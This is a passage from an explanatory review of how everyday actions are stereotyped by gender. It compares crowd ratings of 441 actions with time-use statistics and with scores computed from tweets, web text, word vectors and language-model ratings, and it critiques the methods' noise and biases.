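| Paying bills (US: managing finances) | 48% | 60% |
| Car repairs (US: all vehicle care) | 23% | 25% |

This comparison is rough because the countries differ, the categories don't quite match, and the American figures include people who live alone and have to do their own laundry. Still, the Swedish participants got the broad pattern right, rating car repairs as clearly male and laundry and cleaning as clearly female.

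Paying bills is an exception. Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues classed it among the tasks that men typically do, along with home repairs and changing light bulbs, but their participants thought that couples now share it about equally. In the United States, more women than men manage household finances on an average day (3.7% compared with 2.6%). Sweden may be different, but the example shows that a task can still be considered masculine even though current behavior may not support that view.

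An activity can also look more or less gendered depending on whether one counts people or hours. Women are about 45% of the Americans who do lawn and garden work on an average day, which makes it close to neutral by headcount. But the men who do it spend 2.3 hours on it and the women 1.4, so women do only about a third of the total hours. Similarly, women are 41% of the people who play games but account for about 32% of the hours. The same survey could therefore support both a rater who calls gardening neutral and one who calls it slightly masculine.

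### Do people learn stereotypes from what they see?

If estimates follow reality this closely, people may be learning from observation. Christa Nater and colleagues tested that idea using opinion polls from 22 nations in 1995 and 40 nations in 2023, with more than 25,000 respondents in total. The polls asked about traits, not activities. According to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026), most respondents in every nation saw men as more "agentic" (ambitious and courageous) and women as more "communal" (affectionate and good with people).

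These beliefs varied in strength with the division of labor. More people thought of women as communal in nations where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs, and more people thought women and men were equally competent in nations where women earned more university degrees. Alice Eagly, one of the researchers, puts the conclusion strongly when she says that "gender stereotypes are not fiction" (Northwestern University, *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men across nations*, 2026).

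Some of the evidence fits this account less well. In nations where women had more political power, people described women as more communal but not as more agentic. The researchers think this is because women in government tend to run departments for families and children, not finance or defense. Beliefs about what men do can also change without much change in beliefs about what men are like. The Swedish participants believed that men had taken on far more traditionally female work, with their average estimate rising from 13% for 1950 to 34% for 2017. Yet they gave men almost the same ratings for positive feminine traits in both years (3.83 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale). By contrast, they thought women's positive masculine traits had risen from 3.26 to 4.20.

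It is also hard to tell whether the stereotypes or the differences in what women and men do came first. Gygax and colleagues considered the argument that an estimate shouldn't count as a stereotype if it is no more extreme than reality, but they didn't think their data could settle the matter. In their example, if a society believes that women are worse at mathematics, girls may avoid careers in it, and people who share the belief will expect few mathematicians to be women. Their estimate will then be accurate, partly because the belief discouraged girls from entering the field. The comparison between nations has the same weakness, since a country that sees women as natural carers may steer more of them into caring jobs.

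Beliefs about how many women and men do a job can also go together with beliefs about who would be good at it. Gygax and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents aged 12 to 17 judged who would succeed in 15 occupations, on a scale from "only men" to "only women". Their answers followed the same pattern as other people's estimates of who works in those jobs. A boy who correctly believes that few men become nurses may conclude, with much less justification, that he would be bad at nursing.

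### What carries over to the 441 actions

The order of the 441 rating scores is probably more reliable than their exact values. When the German study changed the wording of its question, the order stayed nearly the same, and the British estimates were in roughly the right order even though they were too close to the middle. But the German averages came from about 150 people per version and the British ones from 281. Herdağdelen and Baroni's study used much smaller panels, so even the order will be unreliable for actions with similar scores.

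The difference between naming the minority and naming the majority shouldn't affect the ratings of the 441 actions in the same way, because the scale named both genders. The direction of the scale and the gender of the raters might affect them. Herdağdelen and Baroni describe only one version of the scale, from feminine to masculine, and didn't record the raters' gender.

Accuracy is harder to carry over because the scale has no percentages. "Typically feminine" could reasonably describe something that women do 70% or 99% of the time, so a score of -1.60 cannot be called too high or too low for a particular percentage. At most, one can check whether the score is on the correct side of zero and whether more lopsided activities have more extreme scores.

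A few of the ratings can be checked against data on what women and men do. "Become nurse" is rated -2.00, on the female side of the scale, which is correct since about 90% of nurses in Sweden are women. "Generate revenue" is rated 0.71, on the male side, which is also correct if it means working for pay, since 43.6% of American men and 35.8% of American women work on an average day.

The rating for "Freshen up", -1.60, matches behavior less well. The nearest activity in the American survey is grooming, which 82.6% of women and 76.9% of men do on an average day. Women spend somewhat longer on it, but the gap is small compared with the one for laundry. The raters were probably responding to the phrase, which people may say more often of women than of men, rather than estimating who washes and gets dressed. Another phrase for the same behavior might have scored much closer to zero.

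Many of the other actions have no statistic to compare them with. For example, no survey counts how often people "choose love", rated -0.80 in the printed sample, or "enjoy power", rated 1.29. Both scores look like the beliefs in the international polls that women are affectionate and men are ambitious. The scores could be excellent evidence of what people expect without being evidence of what women and men do.

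### From an average to a person

Even a perfectly accurate belief about a group leads to many mistakes about its members. Laundry is a good example, because the real figures are far from even. Suppose that 1,000 Americans, 510 women and 490 men, go about an average day. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 23.9% of women and 8.4% of men do laundry on such a day, which comes to about 122 women and 41 men. Women's share is

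122 / (122 + 41) = 0.75

Suppose someone knows this figure exactly and has to guess the gender of each person doing laundry. The best strategy is to say "a woman" every time. That guess is wrong about all the men, who are 41 of the 163 people, or one in four. Better information about the average won't reduce these errors, because the guesser already knows the average exactly.

Reasoning in the other direction is worse. Of the 510 women, 388 do no laundry that day, so anyone who assumes that a particular woman did some will be wrong 76% of the time. "Most people doing laundry are women" and "most women are doing laundry" are easy to confuse, but on an average day only the first is true. (Over a week the second might become true as well, since many people do laundry on only one or two days.)

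People often treat a likely gender as a certain one. Gygax and colleagues describe a well-known riddle in which a father dies in a car crash, his injured son arrives at a hospital, and a surgeon exclaims that the boy is "my son". In one study, many people couldn't solve it, although they presumably knew that some surgeons are women and could have worked out that this one was the boy's mother. Some instead questioned whether the surgeon was really the boy's parent, even though that is given in the riddle.

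Labels such as "feminine activity" are also a poor guide to what a particular person likes. In two studies reported in *Beyond the Joy Deficit*, Ruben, Hecht and colleagues (2026) had 308 and 399 American adults rate how much they enjoyed, or would enjoy, activities that earlier research had classed as masculine, such as lifting weights and watching sports, or feminine, such as baking and talking on the phone with a friend. People who enjoyed one type tended to enjoy the other, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67.

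Women enjoyed the feminine activities more than the masculine ones. But straight cisgender men enjoyed both types about equally. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 4.49 for masculine activities and 4.41 for feminine ones in the first study, and 4.51 and 4.66 in the second. Straight cisgender women averaged 5.00 for feminine activities in the second study, only about a third of a point above the men. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random one of these men would enjoy the feminine activities more than a random one of these women about 38% of the time.

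## How is an action's gender score computed from text?

Herdağdelen and Baroni found 21,442 actions on Twitter. Having people rate them all, with five answers per action, would have required more than 107,000 answers, so they estimated the scores from text. An action's text score is positive if the text links it with men and negative if it links it with women.

The researchers used two methods. On Twitter, they counted how often men and women mentioned an action, no matter who was doing it. If a man tweets that his sister became a nurse, that counts as a male mention of "become nurse". On ordinary web pages, they counted how often the writer described a man or a woman doing the action, so "She became a nurse" counts as a female mention, whoever wrote the page.

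### Twitter: who talks about an action

The Twitter method assumes that people tweet about what matters to them, so an action that one gender mentions unusually often is probably typical of that gender. Twitter was a promising source in 2009. It had until recently shown users the prompt "What are you doing now?", and a market research firm that sorted 2,000 American tweets that year classed about 41% as "pointless babble", such as "I'm eating a sandwich".

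Herdağdelen and Baroni started with 97 million tweets and kept the 34 million that appeared to be in English. Twitter didn't disclose users' genders, so they checked the first name on each user's profile against lists of common American names for men and women. They discarded everyone whose name was on neither list. This left 5.2 million tweets from users they took to be men and 5.9 million from users they took to be women, with about a million users in each group.

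They then reduced every word to its dictionary form, which turned "The schools were closed" into "the school be close". Finally, they searched the tweets for each phrase from OMCS, allowing up to one extra word between the words of the phrase, so "became a nurse" and "becoming a nurse" both count as "become nurse".

About half of the mentions that came with a pronoun used "I", so people often tweeted about both their own actions and other people's.

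### Web pages: who does it

The web pages came from ukWaC, the two-billion-word British collection that Herdağdelen and Baroni had already used to identify verbs. It dates from 2005 to 2007 and has no information about who wrote each page, so they relied on the sentences. When they found an action, they looked to its left for the nearest pronoun or proper name in the same sentence. "He" or a man's name made it a male mention, and "she" or a woman's name made it a female one. For example, "Jack tried to solve the problem" is a male mention of "solve problem". If the nearest pronoun was "I" or "they", the sentence didn't count for either gender.

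This method assumes that people associate an action with whichever gender writers most often describe doing it.

### From counts to a score

The simplest score would be the percentage of mentions that are male, but that would be slightly unfair on Twitter because the women's tweets contained more text (89 million words and symbols, compared with 82 million for men). If both genders mentioned an action at the same rate, only about 48% of the mentions would come from men. The score therefore compares the number of male mentions with the number one would expect if gender made no difference:

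s = (m − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Here

- s is the text score,
- m is the number of male mentions of the action,
- n is the total number of mentions, male and female,
- p is the male share of the mentions of all the phrases put together.

The expected number of male mentions is np. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far m would typically stray from np by chance if each mention were the toss of a slightly uneven coin. A score of 2 means the action has two standard deviations more male mentions than expected.

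The formula printed in the paper has m − p in the numerator. This must be a mistake for m − np, since the paper describes subtracting the expected value, which is np. With the printed version, any action that even one man mentioned would have a positive score and count as masculine. But the paper lists "go bed" and "come home" among the most feminine actions on Twitter, and at least one man must have tweeted about going to bed.

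Herdağdelen and Baroni don't give the value of p, but the sizes of the two sets of tweets suggest about 0.48. Suppose an action has 100 mentions and 58 of them are male. The expected number is 48 and the standard deviation is about 5, so the score is

(58 − 48) / 5 = 2.0

Now suppose another action has 10,000 mentions and 5,800 are male. The expected number is 4,800 and the standard deviation is about 50, so the score is

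(5,800 − 4,800) / 50 = 20

Men account for 58% of the mentions both times, but the second score is ten times higher.

The formula measures how unlikely the difference would be by chance alone. About 5% of actions with no connection to gender would score above 2 or below -2 by chance, but a score of 20 would almost never occur that way. A score of 20 does not necessarily mean that an action is ten times as masculine as one that scores 2.

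Researchers who compare word use in two collections often treat these questions separately. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, distinguishes tests of whether a difference is significant from measures of its size, such as the log ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a phrase's relative frequencies in the two collections. In both examples above, men use the phrase about 1.5 times as often as women, so the log ratio is the same (0.58, using logarithms to base 2). However, the log ratio doesn't account for the amount of data. An action with only three mentions, all by men, has an infinite log ratio.

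### Why common phrases top the lists

Rare actions can't get high scores, however one-sided they are. An action with only 25 mentions, all of them male, scores 5.2, while one with 10,000 mentions, 51% of them male, scores 6.0.

This affects the lists of the ten most masculine and ten most feminine actions that Herdağdelen and Baroni published for each collection. Some of the entries are:

| Collection | Most masculine | Most feminine |
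|---|---|---|
| Twitter | make money, get free, make playoff, unite state, operate system, go down | go bed, feel like, want go, feel good, make cry, go school |
| ukWaC | take over, think himself, do in, do what, become king | give birth, take place, find out, become pregnant, let know, see herself |

Some of these fit familiar stereotypes, but many are very common phrases, such as "feel like" and "find out". "Become nurse" isn't in either top ten, although the raters gave it the lowest possible score. "Go bed" could be near the top because women mention going to bed far more than men do, or because they mention it slightly more and everybody mentions it a lot. The lists don't include the counts, so there is no way to tell which.

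The scores also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the formula treats every mention as independent even though people repeat themselves. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* warns that this kind of model flags large numbers of words as unexpectedly frequent. In the example with 58 male mentions out of 100, ten of the 58 might have come from one account that kept posting the same advertisement. If that account were counted once, there would be 49 male mentions out of 91, and the score would fall from 2.0 to 1.1.

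Very active accounts were common enough to matter. For *Discriminating Gender on Twitter*, Burger, Henderson and colleagues collected tweets during the same period, and the number per user ranged from one to nearly 4,000. They also describe spam as endemic to Twitter. "Make money", "earn money" and "get free" were among the ten most masculine actions on Twitter. All three sound like advertising, so spam accounts with men's names may have contributed to their ranking.

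Counting people instead of mentions would largely solve this problem. *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) did this to look for words that distinguish women's tweets from men's. It compared the fraction of women who used a word at least once with the fraction of men who did, so a person who wrote it 50 times counted once.

### How many actions appear in the text

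Herdağdelen and Baroni found 43% of the actions in OMCS on Twitter and 47% in ukWaC. For all OMCS phrases, including non-actions such as "door knob", the figures were 51% and 54%. Twitter's coverage was almost as high as ukWaC's even though the tweets they used contained less than a tenth as much text. This makes sense if people write more about daily life on Twitter.

The researchers don't describe a minimum number of mentions, so an action may need only one to get a score. On Twitter, an action mentioned only once scores about 1.0 if a man mentioned it and about -1.0 if a woman did. For the rarest actions, one person's tweet could therefore determine whether the score is masculine or feminine.

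Coverage of the rated actions is much higher, because the researchers chose them from actions they had already found on Twitter. All 441 have a Twitter score, and 433 (98%) have a ukWaC score.

### Guessing gender from a name

The Twitter method depends on names to identify the writer's gender, and the ukWaC method uses them when a sentence has a name instead of "he" or "she". Both use the same lists, which come with *Name Gender Guesser*, a program that Herdağdelen published on GitHub as amacinho. One list has names from the 1990 US census. The other has the 100 most popular American names for girls and for boys in each year from 1960 to 2010.

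Herdağdelen and Baroni had no record of the users' real genders, so they checked their guesses indirectly. They took equal numbers of users classed as male and female and counted how many in each group had written certain phrases. The female group made up 93% of the users who wrote "my husband" and 90% of those who wrote "my boyfriend". The male group made up 87% of those who wrote "my wife", but only 73% of those who wrote "my girlfriend".

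Random guesses would have given about 50% each time, so the guesses were much better than chance. Some men have husbands and some women have wives, so the remaining 7% for "my husband" isn't an error rate. Women also use "my girlfriend" for a female friend, which may be why that figure is the lowest.

Other studies suggest that names indicate gender well for many American users. Bamman and colleagues used a similar method on 14,464 users in the United States and found that few had ambiguous names. The median user's name belonged to one gender 99.6% of the time. Burger and colleagues had better information about users' genders because they followed links from Twitter profiles to blogs where people had selected a gender from a menu. A program they trained on these users identified gender correctly 89.1% of the time from the name field alone.

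Herdağdelen and Baroni's users weren't necessarily American, and a name's usual gender can vary by country. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of Andrea, usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. They compared a popular program's guesses with the genders that 19,924 social scientists had reported in a survey. The program was wrong 4.6% of the time overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. For Chinese women, the error rate was 43%.

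Better software can't do much about names that both women and men use. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested three language models and two older tools on 10,000 Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. For the most ambiguous names, every tool would have been right about only 51% or 52% of the people who have them. Even always choosing the more common gender would have been right only 55.5% of the time.

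If mistakes in sorting tweets by gender are unrelated to what people tweet about, they move the scores closer to zero without changing their sign. Suppose 10% of men's tweets end up in the female set and 10% of women's tweets end up in the male set. In the earlier example, 58 male mentions out of 100 would become about 56, because the male set loses 5.8 mentions and gains 4.2. The expected number would rise from 48 to 48.4, and the score would fall from 2.0 to 1.6. Mistakes that mainly affect one group of users are more harmful, because that group's favorite topics then count toward the wrong gender.

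Even an accurate list puts everyone in one of two categories, so it always misclassifies nonbinary people. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that guessing someone's gender is objectionable because it overrides the person's own account, but that the guesses can still give valid measurements of differences between women and men as groups. They think researchers should use such guesses only when there is no other reasonable way to get an important benefit. Herdağdelen and Baroni used their guesses to describe actions rather than to make decisions about users, which is less harmful. Their scores still provide no information about which actions people associate with nonbinary people.

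*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of how often researchers cite authors with different first names, objects that these methods take a property of a name and assign it to the person. It draws conclusions only about names. On that view, a positive Twitter score means that users with names like Jack mention an action more than users with names like Mary. This claim is narrower than one about men and women, but closer to what the researchers measured.

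### The users who disappeared

Only about a third of the English tweets came from users whose names were on the lists, which is typical for Twitter. In *Demographer*, Knowles, Carroll and Dredze (2016) tried a much longer list of American names on a sample of tweets in all languages, and it matched 31% of the names. Many users have names that are uncommon in the United States or write their names in another alphabet. Others don't give a name at all, such as the "King of Pittsburgh", an example from Burger and colleagues.

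Knowles and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether some groups are more likely than others to leave out their names, and that discarding users who do so could bias the results. For instance, if men who love video games tend to choose joke names, the remaining men will seem less interested in games than men on Twitter were.

Pipal and colleagues show how large this sort of effect can be with race instead of gender. They asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess the race of North Carolina voters from their names, and it labeled only about half of them. The unlabeled voters were disproportionately older and Black. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but using the model's labels gave a gap of about 10 years. Both wrong and missing labels contributed to the error.

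### Matching the wrong words or the wrong person

Searching for dictionary forms with a gap between them finds different wordings of the same action, but it also finds phrases that aren't actions. "Unite state" and "operate system" are both among the ten most masculine actions on Twitter, and they almost certainly come from "United States" and "operating system". Herdağdelen and Baroni note that "long holiday" would match "longing for holiday". The gap probably explains why "add basket" is in the feminine top ten for ukWaC, since "Add to basket" is a button on British shopping sites.

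The search also misses some mentions. For the action "build snowman", it finds "build a snowman" but not "build a big snowman", which has two words between the verb and the noun. Neither method checks for negation, so "She never became a nurse" counts as a female mention of becoming a nurse.

In ukWaC, the nearest pronoun or name may not belong to the person doing the action. In "He saw the woman become a nurse", the nearest pronoun or name to the left of the action is "he", since "woman" is neither, so the method counts a man becoming a nurse. Sometimes no person is doing the action. "Take place" describes events, but it ranks among the most feminine actions in ukWaC. A sentence such as "The wedding she planned took place in June" would count as a woman taking place.

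Writers also use "he" for people in general. Herdağdelen and Baroni suspect that this is why vague phrases such as "do in" and "do what" scored as strongly masculine in ukWaC. The habit may be part of a wider tendency to think of people as men. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* analyzed more than 630 billion words of English and found that writers use even "person" and "people" more like words for men than words for women.

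Using "he" in this way distorts the scores mainly when writers do it more with some actions than with others, as they seem to with "do what". If they did it equally often for every action, the effect would mostly cancel out, because it would also raise p, the overall male share.

The comparison with p can also be misleading when a collection mentions men much more than women. Herdağdelen and Baroni don't give p for ukWaC, but if it were 0.7, an action with 60 male mentions out of 100 would score -2.2. That would make it feminine, even though most of the people described doing it were men.

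## How well do text scores predict the ratings, and why do they differ?

Herdağdelen and Baroni compared their text scores with the crowd ratings of the 441 actions. Actions linked with men in the text tended to be rated masculine, but the match was loose. The paper's main reported figure covers only about half of the actions.

### Two ways to measure the match

Rating scores run from -2 to 2, while a very common phrase can have a text score of 20 or more, so the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. They ranked the actions from most feminine to most masculine, once by rating and once by text score, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the two rankings match. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

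They also tested whether text scores could separate masculine actions from feminine ones. They excluded the 61 actions with a rating score of exactly zero, leaving 380. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of actions whose text score and rating score have the same sign. However, accuracy depends on the cutoff between masculine and feminine. If all the text scores were a little too high, many feminine actions would score above zero even if the actions were in the right order.

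The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. The curve shows the shares of masculine and feminine actions above the dividing line as the line moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen masculine action has a higher text score than a randomly chosen feminine one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### The results

The methods that covered 98% to 100% of the actions had rank correlations with the ratings of 0.27 to 0.35. With over 400 actions, chance would almost never produce correlations this high, but they are still fairly low. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a method with a correlation in this range would put about 60% of pairs of actions in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% for random guessing.

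The results for separating masculine from feminine actions were similar:

| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Accuracy | Actions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (ukWaC) | 0.64 | 61% | 375 of 380 |
| Twitter | 0.65 | 61% | 380 of 380 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.67 | 59% | 375 of 380 |
| Only actions on which both scores have the same sign | 0.76 | 70% | 205 of 380 |

Scores from Twitter predicted the ratings about as well as scores from ukWaC, with much less text. Averaging the two scores gave a slightly larger area under the curve but lower accuracy. The drop in accuracy is only seven or eight actions, so it probably doesn't mean much.

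Herdağdelen and Baroni compare these accuracies with the 50% expected from random guessing. But a program that called every action masculine might do better. If 58% of the 380 actions were rated masculine, for example, it would be right 58% of the time, almost as often as the text scores. Herdağdelen and Baroni don't report how many actions were rated masculine.

The text scores predicted the ratings best for the 231 actions that both sources put on the same side of zero, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The paper's abstract describes this result and the area of 0.76 as achieved "with high recall", which usually means that a method finds most of the relevant items. But 231 is 52% of the 441 actions and 205 is 54% of the 380, so getting results this good requires leaving nearly half the actions without a label.

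### Could the method label 10,000 actions?

Herdağdelen and Baroni had text scores for more than 20,000 actions. If the rated sample was representative, they expected the two sources to agree in sign on about half of these actions, which would let them label about 10,000 "reliably".

That is too optimistic even if the sample is representative. At 70% accuracy, about 3,000 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, and a program using them would treat those feminine actions as masculine or masculine actions as feminine.

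The 70% also leaves out two kinds of phrase that would be among the 10,000. It doesn't count actions that people consider neutral, which were 26 of the 231 on which the sources agreed. It also doesn't count phrases like "do what", because the researchers had already removed everything that most raters called meaningless (27% of the phrases with enough raters). Nobody has removed such phrases from the larger dataset. If meaningless phrases are as common there, and the sources agree on them as often as on other phrases, the 10,000 labels would divide up roughly as follows:

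| What raters would make of the phrase | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| They would agree with the label | 4,530 |
| They would choose the opposite gender | 1,940 |
| They would call the action neutral | 820 |
| They would call the phrase meaningless | 2,710 |

So fewer than half of the labels would match what people think. The list could still be a useful starting point for human raters, who would have fewer phrases to check, but it wouldn't be good enough for a program to use unchecked.

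### Talk, reports and expectations

The Twitter and ukWaC scores agree even less with each other than with the ratings. Their rank correlation is 0.19, and no action is among the ten most masculine in both collections or among the ten most feminine in both.

Herdağdelen and Baroni suggest that such mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes, because each source may measure something different. Twitter shows what women and men like to talk about, web pages show what writers report them doing, and the ratings show what people consider typical.

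For example, men on Twitter mentioned "resolve issue" relatively often, but the web pages linked it with women, and the raters also found it slightly feminine. Women on Twitter mentioned "come out" relatively often, while the web pages linked it with men and the raters found it slightly masculine.

In other cases, raters associated an action with one gender, but the other gender tweeted about it more. Women tweeted more about "build snowman" and "want revenge", which raters considered masculine, and men tweeted more about "take note" and "get assistance", which raters considered feminine.

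For example, a mother who tweets that her sons are building a snowman adds a female mention to an activity that she may well associate with boys. "Get assistance" has a rating score of -1.33, perhaps because of the stereotype that men don't like to ask for help. That stereotype could be widespread even if men often tweet about getting help or offering it to customers.

### Could the mismatches be noise?

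A simpler explanation is that all three measurements are noisy. The ratings of "resolve issue" and "come out" were both close to neutral, and about five people rated each action, so one or two different answers could have changed the sign of either rating. The mismatch would then have disappeared or moved to the other text source. "Get assistance" is a stronger example because its rating is further from zero.

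The text scores are also unreliable for rare phrases. Suppose men write 60% of the tweets about some action in the long run, and any share above 48% counts as masculine. The score would have the wrong sign about 1% of the time with 100 tweets, but about one time in six with ten tweets.

Some odd scores near zero may also be due to a small number of mentions. "Build nuclear weapon" is among the ten most neutral actions in ukWaC, although most people would probably associate it with men. Writers usually describe countries as building nuclear weapons, so few of those sentences would have counted toward either gender.

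The published accuracies provide a rough test of the noise explanation. Imagine two people who guess whether each action is masculine or feminine. Each is right 61% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

- both are right 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% of the time,
- both are wrong 0.39 × 0.39 = 15% of the time,
- so they agree on 52% of the actions, and are right about 37 / 52 = 71% of those.

The real text scores agreed on 55% of the actions that both covered, and were right about 70% of those. Two weak predictors with unrelated mistakes would get almost exactly the same results, so the higher accuracy where the scores agree doesn't require any special connection between talk, reported behavior and stereotype.

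When ukWaC and Twitter disagreed about an action, each matched the raters about half the time. ukWaC's score had the same sign as the rating for about 229 of the 375 actions with both scores. Twitter agreed with ukWaC on about 144 of those, so ukWaC was right on about 85 of the 170 actions where the two disagreed. The raters sided with ukWaC on "resolve issue" and "come out", but they sided with Twitter just as often overall. If people's expectations followed reported behavior more closely than talk, ukWaC should have done better on these 170 actions.

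This doesn't prove that the mismatches are only noise, because two sources that accurately measured different things could also make unrelated mistakes about the ratings. The researchers could have checked by splitting each source's text into two random halves, computing scores from each half, and correlating them, but the paper doesn't report such a test. If the halves correlated at 0.9 for both Twitter and ukWaC, the scores would be reliable, and the correlation of 0.19 would mean that the two sources measure different things. If the halves correlated at only about 0.2, noise alone could explain the 0.19.

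Noise in the ratings can't explain most of the gap between ratings and text. If 68% of the variation in the rating scores came from real differences between actions, a perfect text score would correlate with them at about 0.82 (the square root of 0.68). The observed correlations are less than half that. The rest of the gap must come from noise in the text scores or from real differences between what people write and what they expect.

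### What people don't bother to write

One such difference is reporting bias, since people tend to write about what surprises them and leave out what everyone assumes.

Reporting bias doesn't always distort a gender score. Suppose that 900 women and 100 men become nurses in some region. If writers mention 5% of each group, the text will contain 45 female mentions and five male ones, a small sample with the correct proportions. Now suppose that male nurses are unusual enough for writers to mention half of them, while still mentioning 5% of the women. The text will contain 45 female mentions and 50 male ones, and becoming a nurse may look slightly masculine. A strong stereotype could therefore be harder to detect in text, because writers are more likely to mention people who go against it.

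Twitter might suffer less from this than other sources. Herdağdelen and Baroni cite a study of 3,379 personal tweets in which more than 40% were about what the writer was doing or feeling at the time. In one tweet, the writer had just enjoyed speeding around the lawn on a John Deere. This implies that people mow lawns, which hardly anyone would write outright. But people choose which moments to share, and someone who has mowed the same lawn every week for years may not tweet about it.

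Fiction doesn't report real events, so it gives a different view of what writers expect. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) found that amateur writers, who could have their characters do anything, largely kept to conventional gender stereotypes in their stories. Male characters were more likely to roar (odds of 4.3), smirk (2.7) and kill (1.5). Female characters were more likely to squeal (10.3), giggle (6.7), cook (2.3) and wash (1.8). Neither the genre nor the author's gender seemed to make much difference.

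These differences can't come from an accurate record of who did what, but they also don't show that readers would rate the actions the same way. Squealing had much higher odds than cooking, which may reflect the conventions of fiction as much as what people expect in daily life.

### Word vectors

Many later studies replaced counts with word vectors, or embeddings. A word vector is a long list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the vectors used in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, "scientist" has a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

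A researcher can compute a gender score using the vectors of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "boy" and "girl". Subtracting the female vector from the male one in each pair and averaging the results gives a direction from female to male. The score of any other word or phrase is the cosine between its vector and that direction. An action that never appears near "he" or "she" can still get a score, because its vector may resemble those of words that do.

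The choice of pairs could affect the results. *Robustness and reliability of gender bias assessment in word embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) is about the role of these pairs.

The "people = men" study used a related method on 252 verbs that describe what people do or what others do to them. Overall, the verbs appeared in contexts slightly more like those of words for men than those of words for women. Earlier researchers had sorted the verbs by whether they were more associated with women ("giggle", "gossip") or with men ("kill", "appoint") on Wikipedia.

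Words for women were clearly closer to the female verbs than to the male ones, while words for men were not significantly closer to either group. The study found the same asymmetry for traits. Words for women were closer to traits like "compassionate" than to traits like "brave", while words for men were about equally close to both. The study attributes this to English treating men as people in general, who can do or be anything, and associating women with a narrower range of actions and traits.

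Surveys usually find a more symmetrical pattern, in which people associate men with bravery as strongly as they associate women with compassion. The study suggests this may be partly because surveys ask people to compare women with men, while most writers aren't making such a comparison. Asking for the comparison draws attention to gender and encourages people to divide traits between the two.

This could be another reason for the gap between text and ratings in the 2011 study, since its scale also put "feminine" and "masculine" at opposite ends. If so, text should be better at picking out actions that people consider feminine than ones they consider masculine. Herdağdelen and Baroni didn't report separate results for the two, but anyone could check this with their published data.

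Kerkhof found somewhat similar patterns in online comments. Commenters discussed men relatively more often in connection with work and money, and women in connection with family, home and physical appearance. The stereotypes about men weakened over time, but those about women mostly persisted.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020) used vectors to compare gender associations in language with those of an international sample of people. They also describe experiments in which children heard about an unfamiliar game. Children who heard that "girls are" really good at the game were more likely to think of it as a girls' game than those who heard that "there is a girl who is" really good at it. So text may match people's expectations partly because it helped to form them.

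*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) compares text with statistics instead of ratings. It uses tweets from 2018 to measure gender associations in 51 US regions and 99 countries, and relates them to statistical gaps between women and men in education, politics, economics and health. A match would show that text reflects people's circumstances, but not necessarily what they consider typical.

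### Why actions may lean masculine

The largest recent study of this kind, Guilbeault and Desikan's *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026), computed gender scores for 103,428 English words and phrases with 12 language models, from simple word vectors to a recent commercial model. The more abstract a term was, the more the models associated it with men. Among terms for acts of communication, for example, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and associated with women, while "justify" and "condone" were abstract and associated with men.

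More masculine terms tended to be less concrete, but the correlation was weak for single words (-0.09 on average) and stronger for phrases (-0.25). Verb phrases scored 0.39 standard deviations above the average term on masculinity, while phrases for physical things and other entities scored 0.21 below it. Guilbeault and Desikan connect this difference with the stereotype that men act and women don't. But about half of the link between abstraction and masculinity in phrases disappeared when they controlled for word frequency, word length and part of speech.

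Every action in OMCS begins with a verb, so scores of this kind would probably make the whole list look somewhat masculine. It would therefore be better to compare the score for "pick berry" with the scores for other actions than with zero. Abstraction might also explain some of the difference between actions, but a small part at most. "Enjoy power" and "generate revenue" are abstract and had masculine ratings, while "make doll" and "pick berry" are concrete and had feminine ones. But "catch football" is as concrete as anything on the list and has the highest possible masculine rating.

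### Asking a language model for the rating

Instead of counting, a researcher can now ask a language model to rate a word as a person would. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the questions that people had answered for the word ratings in the Glasgow Norms. They averaged the points on the scale, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than just taking its first answer. If a model gave "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, the rating would be 4.4.

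The models' ratings matched people's less well for gender than for most other qualities, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did best overall, but the much smaller Gemma-2-9B also did well on gender. If most words are close to neutral, the ratings don't vary much and small errors can easily change the order, which may explain the weaker match. The same would apply to the 441 actions, many of which have scores near zero.

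The choice of model also matters more for gender than for other qualities. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models with downloadable weights rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times each. They divided the variation in the ratings into four parts:

- differences between words that all the models share,
- a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings,
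- a model's departures from the others on particular words,
- random variation between repeated answers.

Individual models' departures on particular words made up 34.0% of the variation for gender, the most of any of the 14 scales. The average was 16.9%, and it was only 4.8% for how positive or negative a word is. The models usually gave similar scores for how pleasant a word is, but often gave different scores for how masculine it is. If a researcher used a single model to label actions, the labels could partly reflect that model's peculiarities.

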